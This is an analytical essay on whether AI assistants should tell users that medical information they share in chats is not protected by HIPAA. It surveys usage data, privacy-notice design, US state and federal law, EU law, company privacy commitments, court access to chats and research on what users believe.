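# Should AI assistants warn people when they share medical information that privacy law does not protect?

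## The question and the argument for a warning

People bring health questions to general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They describe symptoms, list their medicines, and upload test results and doctors' letters. A doctor in the United States who received the same papers would have to keep them private under HIPAA, the federal law whose privacy rules bind health providers, health plans, clearinghouses and the firms that handle data for them. As Perrone (2026) explained for the Associated Press in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, HIPAA does not apply to the companies that design chatbots. One proposal is for the assistant to point this out when someone shares medical information. But a warning can also put people off asking, which can harm their health.

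Suppose a woman pastes a lab report with her name on it into a consumer assistant, meaning a chat product that she uses directly and not through a doctor, hospital or insurer. She mentions that she takes an antidepressant and asks whether it is safe in pregnancy. Her message ties her name to her test results, a psychiatric medicine and a pregnancy that she may not have told anyone about. A useful answer depends on which drug she takes, and probably on the dose and the stage of pregnancy, but not on her name. If she thinks of this exchange much as she would think of a medical consultation, should the assistant answer her and also tell her that the law does not treat it as one?

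### How many people do this

Questions like hers are common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Their data come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, which ran from 22 to 28 June 2026 and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. A fifth of adults use chatbots to understand lab results, 22% to learn about treatments, and 18% to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for at least one of the eight purposes, at 44%, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over.

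Pew also asked the 1,306 health users in the sample how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Some 29% answered extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat, and 26% not too or not at all. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the exact wording, which begins "How comfortable would you be". Because the question is hypothetical, a person who answered "not too comfortable" may already have pasted years of records into a chatbot. Pew did not ask these users what they think the law protects.

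For what people actually do, a poll by the health policy organisation KFF is more direct. Among adults who had used AI for health information in the past year, KFF (2026) found that 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. That comes to 13% of all US adults. The companies have started to invite it, too: OpenAI now has a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

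Chat logs show what people share without relying on their memory or candour, though so far this evidence comes from other countries. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information. Much of this was mild, such as an age given as context for a fitness question. But 632 conversations contained direct clinical identifiers such as medical record numbers, and that count probably misses cases like the woman's, because software had removed names from the logs before the analysis.

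### What a just-in-time notice is

A just-in-time notice is a short privacy message that a person sees when she is sharing, or has just shared, the information it concerns. The idea is older than chatbots. WP29, the former body of European data protection regulators, described it in its guidelines on transparency as information given "as and when it is most relevant for the data subject to read". Its example was a line beside the telephone field of an online order form, explaining that the shop will use the number only to contact the buyer about the purchase and will share it only with the delivery service. *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices* (Spice, 2016) gives another example, in which a phone owner learns of an app's request for her contact list when the app tries to open the list, rather than weeks earlier when she installed the app.

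In 2013 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, recommended that mobile platforms tell people just before an app collects sensitive information. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the agency's list of sensitive information included health data, and the staff also wanted apps to get express consent before using it.

For the woman with the lab report, such a notice might read: "HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover what you share in this chat. I don't need your name to answer, so you can leave it out." Several other messages resemble this one but serve different purposes.

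The privacy policy may well contain the same fact, but she has to look for it. Schaub, Balebako and colleagues observed in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (2015) that users ignore such policies because the policies are neither usable nor useful. A notice at sign-up reaches her once, before she has anything to protect. She may have opened the account two years ago to plan a holiday. WP29 reads European law as requiring a free service to inform people before they sign up, but it concedes in the same guidelines that long-standing users will probably not recall what they read at the start. And people choosing an assistant may not be looking for privacy information. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) and found that such information rarely drove the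 choice. Fourteen had chosen mainly by a tool's popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign of stronger security and privacy.

Other messages appear in the chat itself but are not about privacy. "I am an AI" is about who or what is answering. Cao and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires a notice of this sort but does not specify its form. "This is not medical advice" is about how far to rely on the answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their programs are no substitute for professional care. A crisis referral directs a person in danger to human help. The woman could receive all of these messages and still believe that HIPAA covers her lab report. Proposals sometimes fail to distinguish such messages from privacy warnings. The interview study *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) called for just-in-time warnings in mental health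 chats, but its sample wording covers the lack of a therapist's licence and how to reach crisis support, not what happens to the chat.

### The argument

The case for the notice needs five premises.

1. Many users believe that the law protects their health disclosures, meaning anything they tell or upload to an assistant about their own physical or mental health.
2. That belief is often false.
3. A notice at the moment of sharing would correct the belief and let people act on the correction.
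4. The gain would exceed the harm, including the harm to people whom the notice puts off seeking help.
5. An assistant can tell when the notice is true and relevant, and developers can train it to give the notice and check that it does.

Therefore assistants should give the notice.

Each premise could be false, or true only of some people and products, and how much that would weaken the conclusion varies from case to case.

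Premise 1 fails if few users hold the mistaken belief, which could be because most already know the law or because most have never thought about it. The second finding would damage the argument less, since a person with no view still learns something from the notice, while a person who knows the law is only interrupted. Researchers have to ask people what they think the law is, because they can't infer it from how people feel about sharing. Someone may be comfortable because she thinks HIPAA applies, or because she knows it doesn't and doesn't mind. Of the people who told KFF that they had uploaded medical information, 65% were concerned about its privacy, but a person can worry about a leak and still believe the law forbids it.

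To refute premise 2, a critic would have to show that medical confidentiality law usually covers these chats. It may cover some of them. If the woman's hospital had supplied the assistant, HIPAA might well cover her message, and the notice would be false. A subtler problem arises if HIPAA does not apply but another statute, or a promise that a regulator will enforce, gives her much the same protection. "Unprotected" here means only that her message falls outside HIPAA and comparable medical confidentiality law. A notice that left her thinking no law protected it would correct one mistaken belief but give her another.

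Premise 3 makes two claims, and either could be false on its own. People may not read the warning or may misunderstand it, or they may understand it but have nothing left to do. A language model receives the woman's message only after she has sent it, so by the time the assistant warns her, the company already has the report. She can still delete the chat, change her settings or leave her name out next time. To warn her before she sends the report, the developer needs software around the model. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built such software for a simulated ChatGPT and tested it with ten computer science students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*. When a user presses send, a panel flags names, addresses, dates of birth and similar details, and offers to remove them, blur them or replace them with fake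 ones before the message goes. It would flag the name on the lab report but not the antidepressant or the pregnancy, because it does not look for health information.

One could defend the notice even if nobody changed what they shared, because people are owed the truth about where their records go. That position is respectable, but it makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because a notice that protects no one has less benefit to weigh against any harm it does by discouraging people from seeking help.

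Whether premise 4 holds depends on the size of the notice's benefits and harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people see the notice, 30 of them remove their names as a result, and 5 drop the question. The notice does net good only if a dropped question is, on average, less than six times as bad as a name left in. A dropped question could be far worse than that if the woman stops her medicine without asking anyone. She might also still ask but leave out details. Perrone reports that doctors advise giving chatbots as many details as possible, and that participants in an Oxford study of about 1,300 people often failed to supply what the chatbot needed to identify the condition. A warning that led her to withhold the drug's name would make that problem worse. The harm of dropping the question also depends on what she would do without the assistant. Nearly one in five of KFF's health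 users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI.

Premise 5 depends partly on what information the model has. The same model can run in a consumer app and in a hospital's patient portal, and it may have no way to distinguish them unless the operator, the business that built the product, identifies the setting in the model's instructions. The model also has to work out whose information it has been given, since a nurse, a novelist and a worried daughter might all paste in the same report. Sorting messages by sensitivity seems easier, and it does not require working out which law applies. Zaman and Hoque used an open-weight language model to grade the sensitivity of the conversations in their study, and it was right in 188 of the 200 they checked by hand.

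### What survives if a premise fails

Knocking out one premise does not always leave things as they are. Three weaker conclusions are available.

One option is to warn only sometimes. This makes sense if only some people mistakenly believe that what they share is protected, or if repeated warnings do harm. In the donated logs, the median donor had 75 conversations. At the overall health disclosure rate of 21%, warning on every disclosure would give that person about sixteen notices. Warning only on the 3.6% of conversations that Zaman and Hoque graded as high or extreme risk, which include named hospitals and stigmatised conditions, would reduce that to about three. An even narrower rule would warn only when someone shows signs of the mistaken belief, such as by writing "this stays between us, right?"

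Another option is to have the interface give the warning. The company that deploys the model can know which product it is running in, even if the model cannot. A fixed banner, or a panel like Hadi Nezhad and colleagues', does not depend on the model's judgement from one message to the next. The interface can also warn people before they send a message. But simple software would struggle to distinguish the daughter from the patient, so its warnings would be less targeted.

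The last option is to change the defaults, which is the natural fallback if people read notices and then do nothing. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues note that ChatGPT uses people's chats for training by default, and that many users do not know they can opt out. Zaman and Hoque also found that over 95% of the 7,051 memories ChatGPT had saved about the donors followed no explicit request to remember anything. They searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some requests worded differently, but hardly enough to change the overall finding. OpenAI has since replaced that system with one that builds memories in the background. If a company kept health details out of memory and training unless the user asked otherwise, it would protect the woman even if she read no notice. But HIPAA still would not cover her lab report, and if she believed it did, the new defaults would not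 correct her.

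## What the law protects when someone tells an assistant about their health

HIPAA applies to organisations, not documents, so the same page of test results can be covered on a hospital's computers but not on OpenAI's. Whether the woman is right that the law protects her lab report depends on who holds the copy in question and on whose behalf.

### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies directly to health plans, health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert health data from one format to another. The law calls these covered entities. According to HHS, the US health department, providers are covered only if they send information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. A therapist who takes cash and never bills an insurer can therefore be outside HIPAA, though her licence and state law still require her to keep clients' information confidential.

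When a covered entity, such as a hospital, hires another firm to handle patient data, that firm becomes a business associate, and the two must sign a contract called a business associate agreement. The contract sets out the firm's work and requires the firm to follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. The government can also hold the firm directly liable for breaking some of these rules. An organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply with HIPAA.

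A business associate agreement covers a particular job for a particular client, so HIPAA can cover one of an AI company's products but not another. The ChatGPT feature that connects people's medical records to their chats comes with no such agreement, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's separate products for hospitals and clinicians do support HIPAA compliance. Anthropic likewise sells "HIPAA-ready" products to providers and insurers while letting American subscribers connect their own records to Claude.

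While the woman's report is in the hospital's records system, HIPAA binds both the hospital and the company that runs the system as the hospital's business associate. HIPAA also gives her a right to a copy and puts no duty on her, so she can share it with anyone. If she downloads a copy and pastes it into a consumer assistant, the developer receives it from her and is not acting on the hospital's behalf. HIPAA therefore does not cover the developer's copy, although it still binds the hospital as to the original.

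She gets the same result if she asks the hospital to send her records straight to an app. According to HHS guidance on health apps, the HIPAA rules no longer protect the records once an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate receives them at her direction. The hospital is not liable if the app later has a breach. It generally cannot refuse to send the records because it dislikes what the app will do with them or because the app does not encrypt stored data. The answer changes if the hospital supplied the app, because the developer is then working for the hospital and the two need a business associate agreement.

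### Federal, state and European law outside HIPAA

Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that "the U.S. doesn't have a general-purpose privacy law," and that each company therefore sets its own rules for health data. He is right about federal statutes, but companies still face some limits.

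Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The ban applies when a company promises to keep health data private and then shares it, even though the law was not written specifically for medical records. *The Higher Floor*, a policy brief from b.well, a company that connects apps to medical records, cites the FTC's cases against the drug discount company GoodRx, the online therapy company BetterHelp, and the maker of the fertility app Premom. Each had shared users' health data with third parties in ways that did not match its stated practices.

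The FTC announced the GoodRx and BetterHelp cases in early 2023. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp had given advertising platforms such as Facebook the email addresses of people seeking therapy, and it agreed to pay $7.8 million in customer refunds. The FTC also objected that both companies had displayed seals suggesting HIPAA compliance. So the agency has already treated a false impression of HIPAA coverage as a deception in itself, at least where the company created the impression.

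The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is narrower. It requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to tell their customers and the FTC about a breach, and the FTC counts a company's own unauthorised disclosure as a breach. GoodRx paid a penalty under the rule over such a disclosure. The rule defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. Health in ChatGPT looks like such a record because it can combine hospital records with data from Apple Health. A single chat with a pasted lab report looks less like one, so the woman should not count on the rule.

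Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future health, whatever kind of company holds it. A company may collect this data only with the person's consent or as needed to provide what they asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and it must delete the data on request. As b.well notes, a violation also breaches the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets the person sue the company. The first plaintiff sued in February 2025.

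AI companies accept that such laws can apply to them. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that some of what people share through its health feature may be "Consumer Health Data" under the Washington act and a similar one in Nevada. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, covers diagnoses, test results and prescribed medicines that users provide directly. Those categories cover nearly everything in the woman's message, and if she lives in Seattle, the Washington act protects it.

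In the European Union, she would have stronger protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health data in a special category and forbids companies to process them unless she gives explicit consent or another listed exception applies. This rule covers software companies as well as clinics. She can ask for a copy of her data and, in many circumstances, have them erased, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. But the GDPR does not give an assistant a doctor's duty of professional secrecy, which comes mostly from national law and binds clinicians. OpenAI's connected health feature is available only in the US, so a European user would be sharing her report in an ordinary chat.

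### California's law on health chatbots

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act bars health care providers from sharing, selling or otherwise using medical information for purposes not necessary for the patient's care, unless the patient authorises it or another exception applies. A violation that causes the patient economic loss or personal injury is a crime.

Like HIPAA, the Act did not cover most consumer software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 1979* (2026), traced this gap to the definition of "medical information", which includes only information held by or derived from a health care provider or a similar body. A symptom that someone types into an app comes from the user and goes to a technology company, so it does not count as medical information, however intimate it is. Legislators closed the gap for mental health apps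 in 2022 and for reproductive health apps in 2023 by treating the businesses behind them as health care providers.

AB 1979 does the same for chatbots. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026 as chapter 854 of that year's statutes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the signed text. To be a "health care chatbot", a generative AI system with a natural language interface must meet all of these conditions:

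- It gives adaptive, human-like responses.
- It "is marketed as facilitating or supporting health services to a consumer".
- It uses information about the consumer's physical or mental health or wellness to facilitate or support health service to her. This includes what she types, what she lets the chatbot fetch, and what it infers.

A business that offers such a chatbot to help people manage their information, or to diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition, counts as a health care provider under the Act. It must meet the same confidentiality standard as other providers and faces the same penalties.

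The law's text does not mention general-purpose assistants, and no court has applied it because it is not yet in force. Any current assistant gives human-like responses, and one that explains a lab report probably uses health information to support a health service. Most of the argument over whether the law covers these assistants will therefore be about marketing. An assistant whose maker never mentions health in its advertising would seem to fall outside the law, even if millions of people ask it about their medicines.

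OpenAI is not in that position, because it launched ChatGPT Health in January as a way to understand test results and prepare for doctors' appointments. The Assembly committee described the bill as aimed at chatbots "like ChatGPT Health". OpenAI says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but the Act joins its list of purposes with "or", so helping someone manage her own information is enough on its own.

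A better defence is that the health feature OpenAI markets is distinct from ordinary ChatGPT. This would have been more convincing in January, when Health was a separate space with its own memory. OpenAI now says people can ask about their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT, which makes it hard to say where the health chatbot ends. The law may cover the woman who connects no records and pastes her report into an ordinary chat, but this is too unclear to tell her so with confidence.

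An earlier draft would have been easier to apply. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) includes a version that covered any AI model that let people connect their medical records, which anyone can check. The final test is better in that it reaches chatbots that don't connect to any records, but it may let a company avoid the law by toning down its advertising without changing the product.

Another weakness of the final text is that its definition of medical information lists data from mental health apps and reproductive health apps but not "health care chatbot information", the broad category that the same law creates. A user's data will therefore have to qualify as information about a patient's medical history, condition or treatment. The lab report and the antidepressant should easily qualify, but a remark about sleeping badly before exams might not.

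Where the law applies, it could restrict more than disclosure. A company might need a patient's authorisation before training its next model on her chats, because that training is not obviously necessary to provide her with health care. Hospitals, insurers and technology groups opposed the bill, but the chatbot clause remained in the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises their objections, which concern the bill's limits on AI in clinical work.

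Until January, it is debatable whether California's existing law covers these chatbots. The bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, argued that the Act already did, because they are software designed to maintain medical information. The committee disagreed and proposed the explicit wording to remove the doubt.

### What the companies promise

Where no statute gives the woman anything like a doctor's confidentiality, she relies largely on the company's own commitments, which can be substantial but can change within a year.

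In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), OpenAI promised to store health conversations separately from other chats and not to train its foundation models on them. It said health information and memories would "never flow back" into chats outside the health space.

The notice that OpenAI updated on 19 November is different. The company still does not train its foundation models on the records it syncs from a hospital or from Apple Health, or use them to target advertising. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, to improve its models. If memory is switched on, ChatGPT can also save memories from these conversations to personalise later chats. So if the woman connects her hospital account and asks about her antidepressant, OpenAI may use her question to improve its models, even though it does not train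 its foundation models on the synced prescription.

OpenAI has kept the old memory restrictions for chats from the earlier version, which are now in a separate project. But someone who has not read about the feature since January could be quite wrong about how it works now.

When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any of that data already in her conversations stays there until she deletes the conversations too.

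Anthropic announced its own connections to health records in January 2026. Users must opt in and can disconnect at any time, and the company wrote, "We do not use users' health data to train models." That sentence ends a passage about connected records. For conversations in general, Anthropic tells users they can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. Its health data policy also allows it to use aggregated health data to develop, test and improve its services. The January statement may not cover a Claude user who pastes in a lab report instead of connecting an account, so she should check her settings before relying on it.

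The privacy of a chat depends partly on the assistant's default settings. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six large US developers. They found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default and that some kept the chats indefinitely.

All these commitments have some legal force. If OpenAI trained on synced records while its notice ruled that out, the FTC could bring the sort of case it brought against GoodRx. The FTC has also long objected when companies apply a looser policy to data they collected under a stricter one. But the company writes its own promise and can weaken it for data it collects later. HIPAA limits a hospital's use of the lab report regardless of what the hospital tells the patient, and only the government can change those limits.

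### How courts can reach a chat

A valid court order overrides a company's promise to keep chats private. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data when the law requires it, which is a standard term. HIPAA similarly lets hospitals hand over records when a court orders it. Prosecutors and opposing lawyers can seek a chat from the company, demand it from the user or, with a warrant, search her phone.

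The *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI shows that this can affect people who have nothing to do with a lawsuit. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The duty to keep new material ended that September. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. If the woman had deleted her conversation in the summer of 2025, it would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

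A chat differs more sharply from a therapy session in privilege, the rule that lets people keep certain conversations out of evidence. Since *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, federal courts have recognised a privilege for what patients tell licensed psychotherapists in treatment, and many states also have one for doctors. These privileges would not ordinarily cover what someone tells an assistant, because it is not a licensed psychotherapist or doctor.

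Recent rulings on AI and privilege concern legal advice, but their reasoning also applies to health information. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney–client privilege did not protect documents a defendant had prepared using Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and the privacy policy told users that Anthropic might disclose their data. The same month, a Michigan court declined to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT material. However, it relied on the separate protection for work that people do to prepare a lawsuit, which would not help someone who had only asked about her medicine.

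### Is health data worse off outside HIPAA?

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, thinks AI assistants should warn people when they share medical information that privacy law does not protect. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she calls the loss of HIPAA protection dangerous. She argues that ChatGPT "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises", which the company can change at any time.

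I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Harvard Law Today that a medical record loses "a lot of the protections" of federal law when it leaves the hospital system. State privacy statutes, contract law or the law of fraud might still apply. Cohen wrote *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* with Ifeoma Ajunwa and Ravi Parikh. The paper, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, covers the risks and benefits of uploading whole medical records.

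Cohen also notes a practical difference that the legal comparison tends to omit. A doctor who refers a patient with a breast mass to a surgeon sends the imaging, pathology and relevant history but leaves out a psychiatric record from ten years ago, which the patient would share if she uploaded her entire chart to an assistant.

b.well takes the opposite view to Geoghegan: in most cases, it argues, data moving from a hospital into an app that the patient has chosen ends up with stronger protection. The company has a commercial interest in the answer. It makes its business from connecting apps to medical records, and OpenAI named it in January as the partner that would do this for ChatGPT. Its arguments are still worth taking seriously, because several of them are correct.

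HIPAA lets hospitals and insurers share records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient. A hospital that removes 18 listed identifiers from a patient's records can sell the rest without telling her. If the hospital breaks the rules, she cannot sue under HIPAA and can only complain to the authorities. By b.well's count, 23 states have comprehensive consumer privacy laws, and most of these give people rights to see their data, delete them and withdraw consent. HIPAA gives patients no comparable right to have a hospital delete their records.

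That conclusion does not apply to everyone, though. Twenty-seven states have no such law, and only some of the other 23 let individuals sue. b.well claims that a meaningful number of states always require a patient's consent, but even Washington's act does not require it for data a company needs to provide the service she requested. b.well also relies on the CARIN Code of Conduct, which requires an app to get users to accept any material change to its privacy notice. That would answer Geoghegan's worry about changing terms, but the code is voluntary, and b.well does not claim that OpenAI has adopted it. The FTC cases that b.well cites involved companies that broke their own stated commitments, which gives some support to Geoghegan's point that a great deal depends on what those commitments are.

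EPIC's side overstates its case as well. Geoghegan suggests that OpenAI can do what it wants with the health data it collects, which overlooks the limits set by the FTC and Washington State's legislature. An article from Startup Fortune, excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), contrasts a hospital, which cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, with OpenAI, which supposedly faces "no such federal constraint". OpenAI has promised not to sell personal data, and the GoodRx case suggests that the FTC would take action if it secretly did so. But federal law has no general ban that would apply even if OpenAI had never made that promise.

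Cohen's account seems closest to current law. How much protection the woman loses depends partly on where she lives. In Washington, she loses the protection of a law she cannot enforce in court but gains the protection of one she can. In a state with no privacy statute of this kind, she relies on the FTC and the company's promises. Either may be enough, but neither is a duty of medical confidentiality.

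### Which warnings would be true

Premise 2 holds if the mistaken belief is that HIPAA, or something like a doctor's duty of confidentiality, covers an ordinary consumer chat in the US, but not if people believe only that some law applies, because some law nearly always does. In California, the premise will probably hold for fewer products from January.

This limits how an assistant can word an accurate notice. The table lists three short sentences it might use, with an assessment of each. "This is not confidential" is the easiest to misunderstand, because people could take it to mean that strangers can read the chat. Here it means that the company owes the user no legal duty of confidentiality like a doctor's.

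| Situation | "HIPAA does not cover this" | "This is not confidential" | "No law protects this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat in the US | True | True in most states; uncertain in California from 1 January 2027 | False: the FTC Act applies, and so do some state laws |
| Connected health feature, such as Health in ChatGPT | True: the company signs no business associate agreement | True in most states, though the company promises extra limits on synced records; probably false in California from 1 January 2027 | False: the FTC Act applies, as do some state laws and probably the Health Breach Notification Rule |
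| Assistant that a hospital provides to its patients | False, if HIPAA binds the hospital and the developer works on its behalf | False | False |
| Chatbot that meets California's definition, from 1 January 2027 | True, unless a hospital or insurer provides it | False: the company must meet a health care provider's standard | False |
| Consumer chat in the EU | True but irrelevant | Broadly true, but misleading without mention of the GDPR's limits on using health data | False: the GDPR applies |

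## What people believe about the privacy of their health chats

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* provides the closest evidence for premise 1, that many users think the law protects their health disclosures. Jabari Kwesi and three colleagues at Duke University interviewed 21 people for the paper in August and September 2024. All of them lived in the United States and used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about it.

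### Users who thought HIPAA applied

Seven of the 21 people believed that HIPAA or similar health rules governed their chats. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that the terms she had clicked to accept for ChatGPT contained the same promise. A man reasoned that a chatbot able to draw on so much research "should also have access to" the same laws, including HIPAA.

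The word "should" makes some of these answers hard to interpret. Another man said he expected chatbots to follow the same privacy laws as counsellors because the information is just as sensitive. He may have meant that the law already requires this, or that it ought to. Only the first would support premise 1, because someone who wants the law to cover chatbots but doubts that it does is not mistaken.

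Few of the others were well informed. One woman suspected that no law really protected her data, and another hoped that a law did but could not name one. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they told the chatbot. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and only five had tried to. Yet none said they wanted to stop using their chatbot.

Kwesi and colleagues also noticed that people guarded their feelings less carefully than their bank details, and they call the reason "intangible vulnerability". Most people can picture what a thief would do with a credit card number, but they find it harder to picture what anyone would do with an account of their panic attacks, even if they consider it far more personal. One man, who had told a chatbot about his weight because he did not want to burden his wife, worried about hackers mainly if they might get "a credit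 card or maybe...the kids in school". A notice about HIPAA could correct his view of the law and still give him no reason to care, because he does not see how exposure of his chats could harm him.

Nine people wanted the chatbot to detect when they were talking about mental health and offer a privacy prompt or a chat that would not be kept. One suggested a pop-up reading "This is private. Do you want to proceed?" She presumably meant that the subject was private, but a reader could easily think the pop-up was promising a private chat, which is the belief such a prompt should correct.

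The researchers propose a warning for chats that show serious distress or turn to mental health. But its wording is about therapists' licences and crisis support, so it would not correct a user who thought HIPAA covered her chat. They did not test the warning. To support their claim that well-placed alerts make people more cautious, they cite a 2018 paper by Athey, Catalini and Tucker. Elsewhere they quote the same paper as finding that consumers quickly abandon protective technology when it takes extra effort, which is, if anything, a reason to doubt the claim. Their other main suggestion is that companies keep chats only briefly unless the user chooses otherwise, which would help people whether or not they read a warning.

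### Private from whom?

When people call a chatbot private, they often mean that nobody they know will find out or judge them. In KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, an Arizona man named Vince Lahey describes chatbots as "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist". He shares more with chatbots because he does not care what they think of him. Some participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, found a chatbot more private than a person because it would not mock or berate them. Some valued being able to confide in a chatbot before they had come out. But another participant would not discuss his gender or sexual orientation with a chatbot because he feared the government was using it to track transgender people.

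*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) also found that people told chatbots things they would not tell another person. It calls their sense of privacy "illusory" because chats lack the legal protections of clinical care. This is broadly right about the law, but it dismisses the privacy people do have from those they know. If the woman with the lab report asks ChatGPT about her pregnancy instead of asking her sister, she does keep it from her sister. She is mistaken only if she also thinks that OpenAI has a doctor's duty of confidentiality. A notice saying "this chat is not private" would not distinguish between these two kinds of privacy.

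### How many users are mistaken

Nobody has a good estimate of how common this belief is. Even in a random sample, seven of 21 people would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 55%, and Kwesi and colleagues did not sample at random. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, whose members tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology. They also chose people who used chatbots for emotional support, for whom a comparison with therapy comes naturally.

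Other users are more suspicious. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Many were unsure or wrong about what companies did with their data. But they saw chatbots as riskier than search engines, period-tracking apps or health care providers, and cited weak regulation as one of the risks. The sensitivity of the topic may explain much of the difference, since several states now ban abortion and these women had reason to think about who might read their questions. The researchers balanced the sample between people with high and low privacy concern, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common either attitude is.

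*From Awareness to Practice*, a paper by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen for a 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, reports a larger survey, though not on this question. It covered 267 US chatbot users recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. About 61% were under 35, and most had at least a bachelor's degree. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 2.38 to a statement about reviewing privacy policies and 1.98 to one about being confident that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly.

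In a survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 70% of respondents picked medical information as among the kinds of information they were most hesitant to share, compared with 95% for credit card numbers and 83% for phone numbers. That ranking fits the idea of intangible vulnerability, but the survey's privacy questions did not cover what the law protects.

Most other surveys also measure worry. KFF found that 77% of the public was concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, but that figure is weak evidence of how many people think HIPAA applies.

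No representative survey appears to have directly measured whether Americans think HIPAA covers what they tell a chatbot. The closest evidence is about health apps. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 2,014 adult internet users in August and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. One of their 17 true-or-false statements was that HIPAA prevents health apps from selling users' data to marketers. Of the respondents, 37% wrongly answered true, 18% correctly answered false, and 45% said they didn't know. Only one statement, about social media platforms listening through people's phones, drew fewer correct answers.

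Turow and colleagues report the result as "82% of Americans don't know", which is accurate but easy to misread because it combines people who were wrong with people who said they were unsure. Premise 1 concerns the 37%.

ClearDATA (2023), a company that sells cloud and compliance services to health care firms, commissioned a Harris Poll of over 2,000 adults and reported a much higher figure, with 81% assuming that HIPAA protected the data any health app gathered. The 37% is the better figure. Wording can make a large difference, because a question that pushed unsure people to choose would make many of those who told Turow they didn't know appear to believe they were protected. ClearDATA also has a commercial interest in public alarm about health data.

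AARP, an organisation for older Americans, commissioned the most recent survey, of 1,031 adults aged 50 and over, in February 2026. It found that 34% believed that if an AI tool says it is "HIPAA compliant", regulations will keep whatever they enter confidential. It also found that 57% were unsure who would have access to their health information once they had entered it. The first result indicates trust in that claim, but does not show what people assume about an assistant that does not make it.

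A reasonable guess is that about a third of people who use chatbots for health think HIPAA or something like it applies, and that a similar or larger number have no view. This could easily be wrong, because the 33% from the interviews and the 37% from Turow's survey come from different people and different questions, and their similarity may be a coincidence. Beliefs may also have changed since those studies. OpenAI's launch of a health feature in January 2026 could have made the mistaken belief more common, while press coverage of the feature's privacy risks could have made it less common.

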